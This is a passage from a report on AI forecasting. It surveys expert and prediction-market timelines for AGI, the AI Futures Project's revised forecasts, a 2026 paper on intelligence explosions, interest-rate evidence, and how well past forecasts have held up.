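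A law would bind every American company. It would also remove the risk that competitors break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, an issue OpenAI has raised with lawmakers. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block dangerous models, but OpenAI has not said what role the government should play. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down. The Associated Press reported that President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In early December, Amodei was still asking Congress to act.

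Even if an American law slowed AI development, competition with China would remain. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a one-year delay would erase the American lead, and a two-year delay would put China ahead. The lead might shrink more slowly if Chinese companies depend on American discoveries, because an American slowdown would then slow them too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, which will probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

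On this evidence, rivalry probably limits voluntary pauses to weeks or months, and a purely American slowdown to about a year. Anything longer would need an agreement that each side could check. In the racing model that Sandberg cites, the danger rises when teams know how much progress their rivals have made. Inspectors would therefore do best to confirm that a company or country had kept to an agreed pause without revealing how capable its models were.

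## Expert surveys, prediction platforms and scenario forecasts

Forecasts about AI often conflate when machines will be able to do most human work with how fast the world will change after that. Most published dates are only for the first, and the definitions behind them differ widely.

### When the machines arrive

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the round published in September 2026. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions hardly changed between the first three rounds, so new wording cannot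 account for the 12-year drop between 2022 and 2023.

Researchers answered the newest survey, by AI Impacts, in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so their answers are older than the publication date suggests. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 replies. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

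When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 2098. This is odd, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say a similar gap arose in the 2023 round because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, and it does not know why the gap is so large. It would be a mistake to put much weight on any single year, because changing the wording moved the date by 56 years, while eight years of progress in AI moved it by 19.

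The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

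People often quote 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI an even chance, without mentioning that this assumes AGI arrives this century. The typical expert puts the chance that it will at 80%, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to 40%. The experts' median answer for 2065 is 75% under the same assumption, or 60% without it. A straight line between the two unconditional figures reaches 50% at about 2057.

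In July 2026, the central forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. The weak version has to pass a few tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger version must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Neither has to be able to do a person's job. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this kind have moved from about 50 years away to about five.

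Some people think AGI already exists under a looser definition. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 22% said there is already a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample is too small to show how common this view is, but the result shows how much the estimated date of AGI depends on how it is defined.

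| Forecaster | What has to exist | Central date | Earlier central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 2047, a year before |
| AI Impacts | Machines that could do every occupation | 2098 | 2116, a year before |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work | 2050, if before 2100 | – |
| Metaculus | A system that passes several tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | About 50 years away |
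| AI Futures Project | An AI research workforce better than the best human one | 2027 | About 2030 (Lifland) |

### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The date in the last row has moved back and forth. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion takes place in 2027. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median to 2028 by then. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. The group's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, mainly because it assumes AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

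Then the dates moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every 4 months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

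The group acknowledged this weakness in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), writing that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, and their forecast dates hardly changed.

METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled greatly changed the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All its forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group sees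 a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The group reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending recent gains in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched METR's finding, the median was February 2027.

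This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share data. Most use recent data from Anthropic, so if the company's progress in the past year was unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

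The AI Futures Project expects AI that could automate all white-collar work decades before the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI, even though the first milestone is at least as demanding. Different definitions therefore don't explain the gap, but timing explains a little of it, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report.

### How fast the world changes afterwards

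AI Impacts has also asked researchers what would follow high-level machine intelligence. In 2016, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and others, reports that just over half of respondents in 2023 gave at least a roughly even chance of being right to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Many researchers who expect machines to match people only decades from now therefore still take seriously the possibility of rapid change afterwards.

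Few forecasters give separate numbers for when capable AI will arrive and when it will be widely adopted. Scott Alexander does in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He also gives even odds that the "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, will be under ten years. He bases this on personal computers, which took roughly 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and shortens the figure because AI is spreading faster. Adding the two medians gives a date in the mid-2040s. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a gap under three years. If the two are independent, there is about a 6% chance that both happen and AI does half of knowledge work by 2030.

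The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The scale measures the size of the change rather than economic growth, so a high score is compatible with annual growth of 3%.

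Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other forecasters about growth directly. Even in a scenario in which AI overtakes people at most kinds of work by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only a few percent a year, far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. This is a stronger claim than doubting the scenario, because it implies that other bottlenecks would limit growth even if such capable AI existed. But the median forecast doesn't show how likely economists thought much faster growth was. An economist who, like Clancy, saw a 10% to 20% chance of explosive growth after such AI could still give 3% as the most likely rate.

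### The September 2026 joint paper

The forecasters who expect the fastest change usually start with AI research. In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues argued that automating this work might trigger an intelligence explosion, which they define as compressing years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They give no probability or date for the explosion, but they say some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028.

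That date depends on how fast time horizons grow. If they start from 16 hours in the spring of 2026 and double every 131 days, they reach about 1,050 hours by mid-2028, or more than six months of full-time work. At the pace since 2019, doubling every 196 days, they reach only about a month and a half of work. Both figures are for a 50% success rate, so someone would still need to catch the failed projects.

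Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that AI systems produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a researcher a working day, so OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers. They allow that this estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

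To get from there to a tenfold pace in about 1.5 years, they assume that software efficiency takes 4.5 months to double at first and that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take 17 months. The 76% comes from estimates of past returns to research, which may be too high. They date from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. But the estimates also leave out most improvements made after a model's first stage of training, which would tend to make them too low.

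The paper's claim about the rest of the world is much weaker. It says that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation all take time. It recommends that governments require reports on how far companies have automated AI research, and prepare limits on its pace in advance. These proposals make sense even to someone who thinks the explosion is unlikely, because the reports would show whether it was starting.

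### What interest rates imply

Financial markets provide another kind of forecast. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be very high. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to pay them more. In the standard model

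r = ρ + γ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An expected catastrophe would raise rates too, since nobody saves for a future they do not expect to see.

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% when the three economists wrote, and they concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within decades. Through most of 2025 the yield was about 2.5%. That is still an ordinary rate, and government borrowing could easily explain the rise.

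The test detects confidence in explosive growth well, but not a modest chance of it. Suppose the real interest rate is 2%, but would jump to 30% after ten years if growth exploded. A promise of one dollar in thirty years is then worth 55 cents today if no explosion comes, and a fifth of a cent if one does. If investors see a 10% chance of the explosion, they will pay about 49 cents, a yield of 2.35%. At a 50% chance the yield is 4.3%, and at 90% it is 9.6%. So a yield of 2.5% is hard to reconcile with near-certainty of an explosion, but it does not show whether investors put the chance at zero or at one in ten.

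Rates might also stay low even if investors expected explosive growth. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, ordinary workers might save more now in case they lost their jobs. Uncertainty itself also encourages saving. And a trader who is sure that bonds are overpriced may have to wait years to be proved right, so a few well-informed people may not be able to move the market. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, rising expectations of growth should make yields rise.

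High share prices for AI companies are not conclusive evidence that AI will make the economy grow much faster, because a company can become enormously profitable just by taking over work that others used to do.

### Which forecasts have come true

Hardly any long-range forecasts of AGI have reached their target dates, and Sarma and colleagues call this lack of resolved forecasts a major weakness of the field. Short-range forecasts are easier to check, and in 2026 most of them underestimated progress.

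In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. That is only 1.4 doublings beyond METR's result, which would take about nine months at METR's slowest rate. The institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, its report on an earlier survey wave, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

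People who follow AI more closely also missed the acceleration. In August, the fastest of the AI Futures Project's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher known for detailed forecasts of AI progress, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

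Other forecasts have overestimated the speed of progress. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. It was not, by any of the demanding definitions in the table. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has a year left to run. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts both men with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

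That contrast relies partly on a number that is easy to misread. The panel's average expert answered 23% to a question about "rapid progress" by 2030. This was an estimate of the share of panelists who would choose that description at the end of 2030, not the chance that it would come true. A person certain that 23% of panelists would choose it should answer 23%, and so should a person who saw a 23% chance that all of them would. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed this out. Critics also objected that even the slowest scenario described very capable AI, leaving skeptics with no suitable answer.

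People who build AI have an incentive to predict fast progress, because such predictions attract investors and recruits. They also see unreleased models that nobody else can test. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Either the incentive or the inside knowledge could explain that difference. METR visited Anthropic and confirmed a real acceleration, but one far smaller than the productivity gains that staff reported, which helps to separate the two explanations. Outside forecasters can have a stake too. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause, and its November forecast also serves as an argument for one.

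Even a perfect record of predicting AI benchmark scores would not show that a forecaster is right about the economy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores and other measures for 2025. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI forecasts differ by decades, largely because they disagree about whether high benchmark scores lead to wide effects.

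Growth forecasts that assume rapid AI progress are even harder to score, because they can be tested only if that progress happens. Until then, the most useful tests are intermediate ones with a clear outcome. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow change should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads was 26% in August.
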